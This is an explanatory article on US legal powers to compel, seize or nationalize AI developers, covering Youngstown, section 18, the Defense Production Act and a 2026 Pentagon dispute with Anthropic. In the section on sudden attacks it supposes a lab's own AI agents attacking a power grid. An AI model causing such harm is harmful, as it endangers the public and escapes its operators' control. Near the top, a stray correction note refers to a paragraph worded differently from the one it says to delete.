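# Domestic legal powers to compel, seize or nationalize AI developers before international pooling

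## What does it take to control an AI developer?

A small number of companies, known as AI developers or labs, train the most capable general AI models. Most are private firms in the United States, and most of the rest are in China. States have long had legal powers to give orders to private firms, take their property and become their owners. Governments have used these powers on railways, mines and arms factories, mostly in wartime. Whether the powers extend to AI labs now matters in practice because of proposals to pool national AI assets, which means placing them under a joint international project or body. Companies own these assets, so a government would need control of them before it could contribute them.

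### Why joint projects begin at home

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the sequence in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work). The leading labs would merge into the project, and a coalition of democracies would form around it. He put the state first mainly for security. He thought no private company could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying its models, and only a government could guard the data centers. He also thought it mad to give a chief executive sole command of what he expected to be the most powerful weapon in existence.

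Aschenbrenner did not think this had to mean literal nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of the company or its business. He compared the labs' likely position to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private firms that build to the Pentagon's order. He wrote that the labs would join "voluntarily", always with quotation marks, which suggest that they might join under pressure. A company deciding whether to give in to a government threat must first consider whether the government could lawfully carry it out.

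Two years later, few of these political forecasts had come true. Dubach reviewed the essay's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that, as of 21 May 2026, there was no merger of labs and no coalition. The government also had not used the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, for such a project. Dubach calls this result provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027–28 or the end of the decade.

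Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a plan that leaves the labs in private hands. The plan is work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. It is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization set up for satellite communications. Nine founding states would run the project, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they built for it. It would encrypt the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and give each founding state a part, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. Members would also forbid any training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved it.

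This plan doesn't require any state to own a lab, but each member would need a domestic law requiring its companies to get an international body's permission to train large models, which is already a good deal of control. The plan also depends on labs taking the contract. Forethought would attract them with money for training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and the ban would stop them from training large models without permission. Whether a lab would accept those terms willingly is guesswork.

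Other work, including *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), starts from firmer control over AI developers.

[Correction: the paragraph just above, beginning "Other authors start from a firmer grip", is a drafting error and should be deleted. The text continues from here.]

Other papers assume stronger government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out safeguards for a project under the US government's direct control. It treats international agreement as a possibility to prepare for, and includes a unit to develop ways to verify compliance. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its case on espionage, arguing that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. It also notes that a commission on US–China relations formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

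Intelsat is an imperfect guide here because, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* acknowledges, governments were more involved in developing satellite communications than they have been in AGI. The founders of an AI version would therefore start with less control over the technology.

### The dispute in 2026

A contract dispute made state control of AI developers a public issue in early 2026. Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that did not explicitly ban mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that strike without human oversight. The Pentagon, which had also threatened to use the DPA, labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. On 28 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions about the deal on social media. He said it had long seemed to him that AGI might be better as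 a government project, though he did not think this likely on the current course, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026). His remark stopped short of offering to hand over OpenAI.

Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, told his peers that an industry that took white-collar jobs and spurned the military would bring nationalization on itself, and Elon Musk called this a good point, according to Futurism.

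By June the idea had support from politicians on the left and right. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and President Trump spoke favorably of a "partnership", as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). Adam Thierer responded in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejecting both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that an economy finds out which ideas work through competition, and that a government that co-owned AI systems would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He prefers broad taxes or regulations that apply to everyone. His argument is strong against ownership as a way to share wealth, but it has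 less force against Aschenbrenner's worry, because a competitive market does not by itself keep a foreign intelligence service out of a data center.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing.

The administration has so far chosen a much milder course. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk whose topics include "model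 control and accountability". Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

The labs have since asked for more restrictions. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government have authority to block training runs and releases, a power that falls far short of owning the companies. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot. Congress had passed no new law by then, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

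### What a state would need

Model weights come first on most lists, because anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Weights are files, so a state could copy them without taking the company's copy.

To build the next model, the state would need the training code and unpublished methods as well as the weights. Many of those methods may exist only in internal notes and engineers' memories. The state would also need staff and the training data, some of which the developer may hold under license from others. Aschenbrenner put the core research team at a few hundred people and expected them to move to a secure site. A state can take over the building where they work, but any of them might resign.

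Computers are a separate difficulty because the developer often doesn't own them. Anthropic, for example, was renting a data center from Elon Musk, according to a May 2026 Fortune headline. An order against the developer alone might not cover the computers, and Situational Awareness includes the cloud providers in the joint venture for this or a similar reason.

The last element is the company itself, which holds the contracts for leased computers, chips, power and data, as well as those with customers. A state that takes over the company gets all of these contracts along with the company's debts, while one that takes only selected assets may have to renegotiate the remaining contracts.

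Which of these assets a government needs depends on its purpose. A government that wants only to stop a dangerous training run needs none of them, just the power to forbid the run. Forethought's project would train new and much larger models, so methods and people would matter more than the weights of today's products.

### Five degrees of control

| Degree | Example | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
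| Demanding information | Officials order a developer to report every theft of its model weights. | Its property and its freedom to act |
| Directing work | Officials order a developer to serve the military before other customers. | Its owners, managers and property |
| Restricting disclosure | Officials forbid a developer to publish a new training method. | The method, for its own use |
| Taking possession | Officials move into a data center and run it for six months. | Title to the building and machines |
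| Owning | A legislature transfers all of a developer's shares to the state. | Its existence as a firm, under a new owner |

The top three rows are forms of compulsion, in which the state gives orders but the company keeps its owners and managers. Taking possession is seizure, also called requisition, and can be temporary or permanent. Owning is nationalization when the state acquires the company or its business.

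The Super Intelligence Force's current work belongs at the top of the table. Stan reports that one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that its leaders have told companies they will not tolerate delayed notification. Amodei's proposed power to block training and Forethought's ban on unapproved runs both count as directing work.

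The rows are only roughly ordered by how much control a state gets. A government order that claims all of a lab's computers for government work could leave the shareholders with little more than legal title. A small shareholding may give the state no say unless it comes with special rights. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes one such right, "golden shares" that let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety.

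### Three questions for a court

A company that resists will probably sue. An American court would then ask three questions about the government's action, and a good answer to one would not make up for a bad answer to another.

American officials can commandeer a business only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives them the power. If they rely on a statute, they may run into the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before they accept that a statute grants a power of vast importance. The doctrine is the biggest obstacle when the statute is old and broadly worded. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 with factories and materials in mind, so a judge could question whether it clearly lets the president run an AI lab. A new statute that named AI developers and spelled out the power would largely remove this objection.

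*Must the government pay?* The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In American law, a taking is a state act that amounts to acquiring private property. Physical seizure is the obvious case, but a regulation can also count if it goes far enough. A company that proves a taking usually gets money, and the government keeps what it took. For firms of this size, the cost could still determine whether the government goes ahead. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing is hard to reconcile with the amendment.

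*Does it breach a protected right?* An order not to publish research may violate freedom of speech. A seizure without notice or a hearing may violate due process, the guarantee of fair procedure before the state deprives someone of property. Paying compensation does not remedy either violation. British and other European courts ask broadly similar questions, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects both property and expression.

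If officials ordered a lab to hand over a copy of its weights, the lab would argue that no statute covers the order and that the copy is a taking. The government would reply to the takings claim that the lab still has the original. The lab might also object that it never got a hearing.

The company would first and most want an injunction, a court order that tells a party to do something or to stop. A judge can grant a temporary one while the case runs, after weighing how likely the company is to win, whether it faces harm that money could not repair, and where the public interest lies. A company whose only complaint is about payment will seldom get one, because money can repair that harm. A claim that the government's order is unlawful and would expose trade secrets has a better chance. Timing matters a great deal, because if government engineers have already spent a week with the weights,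 a judge can order the files deleted, but the engineers will still know what they learned from them.

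## Can a president seize a company, and under what law?

The main American precedent is Harry Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War. He relied on no statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, largely because he had bypassed the procedures Congress had already established for such a crisis.

### The steel seizure

In December 1951 the steelworkers' union gave notice that it would strike when its contracts ran out at the end of the month. The union postponed the strike after President Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them. The union accepted the terms the board proposed in March, but the companies did not, and the union called a nationwide strike for 9 April, according to the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

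A few hours before the strike, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The order left existing contracts in force and allowed dividends. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and said that it was free to choose another course, but Congress took no action.

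Truman could have used three statutes to respond to the steel strike. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him seek a court order delaying the strike for up to 80 days. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 let him seize a plant that failed to fill a defense order. The Defense Production Act (DPA), under a title that has since lapsed, let him requisition equipment and condemn land and buildings, but the government called that process "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Its lawyers gave no reason for not using section 18. Justice Tom Clark pointed out that in September 1918 officials had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enameling company and seized its plant the same day.

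The government relied instead on "inherent" power drawn from the president's roles as chief executive and commander in chief. A district judge rejected that argument on 30 April and ordered Sawyer to end the seizure. An appeals court suspended the order within hours, but on 2 June the Supreme Court upheld the district judge's ruling by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that a power to seize must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had voted down an amendment that would have let presidents seize plants to stop strikes.

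Government lawyers also argued that the companies should wait and sue for compensation. Black answered that the harm to a working business would be hard to measure. He added that earlier cases left doubt about whether owners could recover anything from the government when officials took property unlawfully. An AI lab asking for an injunction could make both arguments.

### What Congress has said about seizure

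Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, which later courts have relied on more than Black's. He thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and he described three situations.

A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. Jackson wrote that a seizure under a statute would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions", and that anyone challenging it would carry a heavy burden. An AI lab would face that burden if Congress authorized the seizure of AI developers, or if a president met every condition of an older seizure law that covered them.

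Where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president can rely only on his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" and expected such cases to depend more on events than on legal theory. The government would argue that seizing an AI lab falls in this zone because Congress had never considered the question.

A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power, and wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed Truman's steel seizure in this category. He wrote that Congress had not left the seizure of private property "an open field", because it had covered the subject with three policies, and Truman had followed none of them. Seizing an AI lab would fall in the same category if Congress had debated and rejected a bill to allow it, or if the president ignored the conditions of an applicable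 law.

Congress has passed no law on seizing AI developers, and the two sides would probably dispute whether that counts as silence. The lab would cite section 18, which is still in force, as proof that Congress has said when a president may seize a plant. The government would reply that Congress's 1947 refusal to authorize seizures concerned strikes, and that a lab seized to protect its model weights is not on strike. That reply has some force because Justices Felix Frankfurter and Harold Burton relied heavily on the 1947 refusal. An administration that asks Congress for seizure power and is refused may therefore be in a weaker position in court than one that never asked.

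### Seizures that stood

Earlier presidents had taken over whole industries and kept them for months or years.

| Seizure | Legal basis | How long it lasted | Who managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, December 1917 | A 1916 act on transport in wartime | Until March 1920 | A federal director general, through railway staff |
| Telephone and telegraph lines, 1918 | A joint resolution of Congress | One year | The postmaster general, through company staff |
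| North American Aviation, June 1941 | The president's combined powers, with no single statute | About three weeks | The army |
| Coal mines, May 1943 | The president's wartime powers | Until October for one mine, Pewee | Company presidents, for the Interior Department |
| Montgomery Ward in Chicago, April 1944 | The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, though its reach was in dispute | Until the workers voted on a union | The Commerce Department |
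| Coal mines, May 1946 | The War Labor Disputes Act | Into 1947 | The interior secretary, as mines administrator |

Nearly all of the presidential seizures of industrial facilities that Justice Frankfurter reviewed in 1952 relied on a statute or came after Congress declared war. Woodrow Wilson acted, or claimed to act, under statutes in all eleven of his seizures. Franklin Roosevelt made twelve before June 1943, when the War Labor Disputes Act gave him express power. Three of those rested on existing law, and six came after Congress declared war. The other three took place between June and December 1941, and Frankfurter thought they were too few to establish a practice.

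One of those three was the seizure of North American Aviation, a California aircraft maker whose workers were on strike. Jackson had defended it as attorney general, and Truman's lawyers later cited it as their main precedent. Jackson answered that the company had binding contracts to supply the government, that the plant contained government-owned machinery, and that the owners had all but consented. Aschenbrenner predicts that labs will join a national project "voluntarily". A lab that already works for the Pentagon and whose managers cooperate would resemble the aircraft maker more than the steel companies, and probably nobody would challenge the seizure in court.

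In 1946 the federal government seized about 2,200 coal mines, practically all the soft-coal mines in the country, according to the Justice Department (1947). Eight days after the seizure, the interior secretary signed an agreement with the miners' union on pay and conditions for the period of government possession, according to *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947). A government that seized an AI lab would likewise have to settle terms with its researchers, who have more job options than coal miners did.

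### Who bears the losses

Pewee Coal lost $36,128.96 while the government held its mine, from 1 May to 12 October 1943. The company's president ran the business during that time as the government's operating manager, according to the Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950). Pewee sued for the whole loss. The court awarded $2,241.26, the part it traced to government control. This covered extra vacation pay and refunds to miners of charges such as lamp rental.

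The government appealed, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) by five votes to four. All nine justices agreed that the seizure was a taking. Officials had made every mine fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property", which made it hard to argue that the seizure was a formality.

The justices disagreed about which losses the government must cover. Justice Black and three colleagues held that a government that runs a business gets the profits and bears the losses, even if the owner would have lost more without the seizure. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would make the government pay only for losses that its own acts caused. He worried about railways and mines that had lost money for years before the government seized them.

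For a lab that spends more on computing than it earns, the difference between Black's rule and Reed's could run to billions of dollars. Under Black's rule, the Treasury would cover the lab's whole deficit for as long as the government held it. Under Reed's, the Treasury would cover costs such as a training run that officials ordered, but not losses the lab would have made anyway. Payment for the use of the property is separate under either rule. Black's rule never got a fifth vote, so a lab could not count on it.

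### Section 18 today

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, now 50 U.S.C. 3816 (*Utilization of industry*), sets out a procedure for seizing a company's facilities. The president must first find that national security calls for prompt delivery of "articles or materials" whose purchase Congress has authorized "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the old Atomic Energy Commission. A government agency then places an order with a company that operates a "plant, mine, or other facility" able to produce them, and notifies it that the order comes under this section. If the company "refuses or fails" to fill the order, the president may take immediate possession of the facility and run it to produce what the government needs, but the government owes rent. Anyone who willfully refuses to fill the order faces up to three years in prison.

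A president could use section 18 in peacetime. For an order above $25 million, however, he must notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. The text also lets either house block the order by resolution, but that veto is probably void because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot cancel executive action by itself. The ruling does not obviously remove the notice and waiting requirements.

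The order has to come before the seizure. Anthropic's refusal of a Pentagon contract in early 2026 would not have been enough, because the contract was an ordinary offer rather than an order. A lab that accepts an order and misses the deadline could also face seizure. Clark noted that the seizure laws of 1916 and 1940 applied only when a company "refused" an order, and that Congress added failure to fill one in 1948. He also observed that an order need not take up a plant's whole capacity. A president could therefore try placing an order for less than $25 million, to avoid the wait that applies to larger orders, and then seize a far larger facility if the company refused.

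The lab's simplest defense is to fill the order, because the president cannot use Section 18 to seize a company that delivers. The law is therefore of little use to a government that wants control of the lab rather than a particular product. It also covers only orders for the American armed forces, which is a further problem for pooling because an international body is not part of them.

It is uncertain whether an AI lab is a "plant, mine, or other facility." The government's best candidate is the data center, a physical site where machines produce the model. The lab would answer that "other facility," read alongside "plant" and "mine," covers only places that produce goods, and that a trained model is a file, which is hardly an article or a material.

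The Montgomery Ward case gives the government some support. The War Labor Disputes Act covered "any plant, mine, or facility" equipped to make or mine articles or materials, and Montgomery Ward was a department store and mail-order house. A House committee that investigated the Chicago seizure assumed that the act did not cover such a company. After Roosevelt seized its properties across the country in December 1944, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the act did cover the company. But the ruling concerned a wartime seizure under a wartime law, and a judge applying the major questions doctrine would want clearer wording than "facility" before letting a president take over an AI lab.

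Even if the government won that argument, the seizure might not include the computers the lab uses. The president may take only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order. A lab that rents its computers may have few facilities of its own besides offices, so the government would probably need a separate order to the company that owns the data center.

### The wartime power

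The other surviving law is 10 U.S.C. 4882, which Congress renumbered from section 2538 in 2021. It applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent", according to the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*. The president may then order "necessary products or materials" from any company that can make them, and the company must fill that order first. If it refuses, or won't sell at a price the ordering department considers reasonable, the president may seize the plant but must pay fair rent. He doesn't have to notify Congress or wait, whatever the size of the order.

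In other respects the wartime law is narrower than section 18. It allows seizure only if a company refuses to comply, not if it merely fails to deliver. It also covers only a "plant" that can manufacture, or that officials think could readily switch to manufacturing, arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". A judge might accept that a model the military depends on is a supply, but it is harder to argue that a software company is a manufacturing plant.

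The law does not specify who decides that war is imminent, and a president would claim the right to decide. Nor is it clear whether an undeclared war counts. Congress never declared war in Korea, and Justice Frankfurter treated the steel seizure as happening when the country was not at war in the constitutional sense. A lab would quote him to challenge a president who used this law during a cyber conflict.

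### A sudden attack

Neither law fits an emergency in which the government doesn't want to buy anything. For example, if foreign hackers were copying a lab's weights, or the lab's own AI agents were attacking a power grid, the president might want to send soldiers into the data center that night.

The president would have a better argument than Truman had. Fisher points out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* that only two of the six justices in the majority, Black and William Douglas, insisted on specific authority in the Constitution or a statute. Burton expressly set aside the case of an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Clark believed the Constitution gives the president extensive power in a grave national emergency if Congress has not prescribed what to do. Frankfurter left open whether a president could make a short seizure that would end automatically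 unless Congress approved it. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two others, thought a president could act to keep the situation stable until Congress decided. He cited Abraham Lincoln, who seized the railway and telegraph lines into Washington without a statute at the start of the Civil War. Congress confirmed that seizure months later.

Jackson gave the strongest reply. He wrote that the framers knew what emergencies were and knew that they give "a ready pretext for usurpation". Yet the only emergency power they wrote into the Constitution was the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. He pointed to Germany between the wars, where the president could suspend individual rights in an emergency and governments used the power more than 250 times in 13 years. He argued that Congress can grant emergency powers quickly and set their limits when it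 does.

The steel case also shows that an urgent need may count for little. The secretary of defense swore that a stoppage would immediately cut weapons production while American troops were fighting in Korea. The companies did not contest this, but Truman still lost. An official who testified that the country would fall behind in AI without a seizure would have a weaker case.

A president who sent soldiers to disconnect a data center during an attack would have a fair chance in court, because the soldiers would be stopping the harm directly and could leave when the attack ended. Keeping the lab for a year to build new models would be much harder to defend. Congress would have had time to act by then, and the president would also face Douglas's argument that only Congress can authorize a seizure or approve it afterward, because a seizure creates a debt to the owner and only Congress can raise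 the money to pay it.

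## What can the Defense Production Act compel?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president give orders to companies, offer them money and demand information from them, while leaving their owners and managers in place. Three of the Act's seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and they provide these powers. The president can no longer use the Act to take property, because Congress let the requisition power in Title II lapse in 1953. When the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, lawyers had to work out what it could make an AI lab do.

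### The powers that remain

Title I contains the powers of compulsion, and 50 U.S.C. 4511 sets out the main ones. The most common is the rated order, a government order that a company must fill before those of its other customers. The president can give an order this priority if he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Defense agencies regularly place rated orders for software and computing services as well as hardware, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

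The president can also "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone he finds capable of carrying it out, so a company may have to work for the government even if it doesn't want to.

The broadest power is allocation, which means deciding who gets scarce supplies. The president can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions, and to whatever extent, he deems necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War the government used this power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents have barely used it since. A president who allocated a lab's services could cite the statute's broad wording but very little case law.

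Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must make an extra finding that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats this finding as a condition on every use of Title I. The requirement probably applies only to civilian distribution, because it appears in a subsection on that subject.

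Defying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000. The fine would be trivial for a large lab, but its managers would worry about prosecution.

Title VII lets the president demand information from any person when he considers it necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. Officials must keep most of what they collect confidential, and refusing to answer can bring a $10,000 fine. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110, which required AI companies to report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). Republicans called the requirement overreach, and the order is no longer in force. Rozenshtein thinks the precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, though the order only required companies to report on their weights,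 not to hand them over.

Title VII also defines national defense for the purposes of the Act to include homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure, and "military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation". A president could therefore use the DPA, unlike section 18, to put an ally's needs first. It is less clear whether he could do the same for an international body, which is not a nation.

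The remaining part, Title III, pays companies to expand production through loans, purchases and, more recently, the purchase of shares.

### The threat to Anthropic

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic originally barred the use of Claude, the company's model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said the government would use the DPA to compel Anthropic if it refused. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, a far more coercive power than the one Biden had used.

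Hegseth dropped the idea in favor of the supply-chain-risk label, which the company challenged in court. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since a Title I order is based on the premise that national defense requires the product, while the label marks the supplier as a danger to that defense. If the government later tried to compel the same company, the label would be useful evidence for the company.

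A threat can work even if the government never places an order. Baker observed that "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" in some cases. By late February, other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. That left Anthropic alone against the government, and nobody could confidently predict how strong the government's legal position would be.

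### Existing products and new ones

The outcome of most disputes under Title I would depend on whether the government wants something the lab already sells. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that officials can make a company accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had intended such a power, it should have written it clearly into the law, and it did not.

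The Commerce Department's regulation at 15 C.F.R. 700.13 partly supports him. A company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may also reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Both rules apply only if the Commerce Department doesn't direct otherwise, so the administration could withdraw them for a particular order. The lab would then have to argue from the statute alone.

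The major questions doctrine also helps the lab. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine has less force here than against powers claimed under many old statutes, because Congress plainly wrote the DPA to direct private industry. Rozenshtein thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products.

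Five possible demands on a lab show how quickly the government's position weakens.

### First place in the queue

Suppose a lab is short of computing capacity and the Pentagon wants to use its model heavily next month. The Pentagon accepts the lab's standard terms and places a rated order. The government could best rely on the Act's plain statement that work under the order "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order", so civilian customers would have to wait.

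The lab could object that the work has little to do with national defense, but the statute leaves that judgment largely to the president. It would have a stronger objection if the order used up nearly all of its capacity, since that would in practice end its civilian sales. The lab could then argue that the president had not made the extra finding the statute requires. If the order were of ordinary size, the government would almost certainly win.

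The government would get the model's output sooner but gain little control, because the lab would keep the weights and decide what to train next. For a joint project, a rated order to a cloud provider might be more useful, because it could reserve the computers for the project's own training run.

### The same model without usage limits

Hegseth was most likely asking for Claude without the contractual limits. The government would argue that this is the same product, because only the terms of sale would change, not the weights or capabilities. If it relied on the priority power, the lab could cite the rule that lets it refuse buyers who won't meet its regular terms. The government's best statutory support is therefore the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate.

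Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't offer Claude without them to anyone. On that view, the government would be demanding a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly authorize. The Pentagon's earlier agreement to the limits would help show that they were regular terms.

Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government, and that seems right for limits that exist only as written terms. The lab's position would be even weaker if it had already relaxed the limits for another customer, because it could no longer say that it offers the product only with them. Its case would be stronger if the limits depended on software filters that its engineers would have to remove and replace.

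Bullock expected a company in this position to obey under protest, since refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. This approach suits a dispute over usage limits because a lab that wins can restore the limits, although it can't undo what the military did with the model in the meantime.

### Retraining without safeguards

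A lab may have trained its model to refuse some requests that the contract permits, so the government might order the lab to retrain it. The government's best textual support would be the Act's definition of "services," which includes the development of a critical technology item. Officials could describe retraining as such development.

The lab would reply that a retrained model is a new product. It could cite Baker's reading of the Act, the rule on services not performed, and the major questions doctrine. It would also cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused the request, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

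The Apple cases are an imperfect precedent because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers and doesn't itself authorize the government to compel production. The DPA does, so the government would have a stronger legal basis. But the cases suggest that judges may be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

The lab could also argue that an order to strip out safeguards violates the First Amendment, which restricts compelled speech. If decisions about training are editorial choices, the order would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and arrange users' posts, the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic curation as protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the principle extends. The government would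 probably respond that a model's output on a closed military network isn't speech to the public in the lab's name. Whether training counts as speech is unsettled, so a lab would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

The government would probably lose on the statute before a court had to settle the speech question. Even if it won, it would need skilled people to do the retraining. The Act exempts employment contracts, so an order to the company could not stop its researchers from resigning.

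### Handing over the weights

To pool a model, a government would need the weights more than anything it could get through the first three demands. Under Title I, it could require the lab to accept a contract to sell a copy, or it could treat the weights as "materials" and allocate them. Under Title VII, it might also argue that weights are information.

The lab's simplest reply is that it sells access to its model but has never sold the weights, so they are an "item not supplied". It would add that Title II of the Act once covered requisitioning property, and Congress let it lapse. If allocation already let officials take whatever they needed, Title II would have had little purpose. The *Youngstown* justices reasoned similarly when they gave weight to Congress's earlier refusal to grant a seizure power.

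The government has a fair answer to the argument from Title II. Every compelled sale transfers property, whether the product is a tank or a file, and a lab that sold a copy of its weights would be paid and would keep the original. The case would probably depend on whether the lab already supplies weights to anyone. A lab that keeps every copy on computers it controls has a stronger argument than the government, but one that has published an older model's weights, or licensed a current model to a cloud provider, would find it harder to claim that it doesn't supply them.

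The information power is a weaker basis for obtaining model weights. It exists to help officials administer the Act, for instance by learning what industry can produce. Demanding the product itself would stretch that purpose, and the confidentiality rule would hinder sharing the weights with other governments.

The order's chances in court also depend on what the government plans to do with the copy. A court might uphold an order to install the model on a classified military network, under license and for the military's own use, because that resembles an ordinary delivery. It would probably reject an order for an unrestricted copy that officials could alter or give to allies, which looks much more like the old requisition power. Obeying first and suing later is riskier here than in a dispute over usage limits, because a later ruling could not fully undo the disclosure.

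### Ending civilian sales

The government might want a lab to serve only the state, either because defense needs all of the lab's capacity or because officials think the model is too dangerous for the public. Its strongest legal basis is again the allocation power, which covers services and facilities and has no fixed upper limit. The government set a precedent for putting military needs ahead of civilian ones when it allocated metals during the Korean War.

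The lab would reply that the president must first make the extra finding, and that a model isn't scarce, since one customer's use of it doesn't wear it out for the next. But the finding applies to the distribution of a "material", so the lab would have to argue that its model is one. It would want to argue the opposite under section 18, which covers orders only for "articles or materials". The government could try to avoid the finding by calling the model a service.

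The government would do better to use the Act to allocate computers. Advanced chips and data centers are scarce, and a president could plausibly find in wartime that the military needed most of a lab's capacity. Taking that capacity away could also stop a training run, although the Act contains no general power to forbid one. If the shortage were real and the president made a proper finding, the government would have a respectable case for a temporary order.

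The government would have a weak case under the Defense Production Act if its real aim was to keep a dangerous model away from the public. The Act exists to supply the country's defense, and withdrawing a product the military didn't need would serve a different purpose. A court might well decide that the president needs a new law to do that.

### Agreements between companies

Title VII also lets the government set up voluntary agreements that let competitors work together on a defense problem without breaking antitrust law. President Trump used this authority for munitions makers in June 2026, during the war with Iran. His memo cited fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks, and it put the defense secretary in charge, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The arrangement took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's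 *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*.

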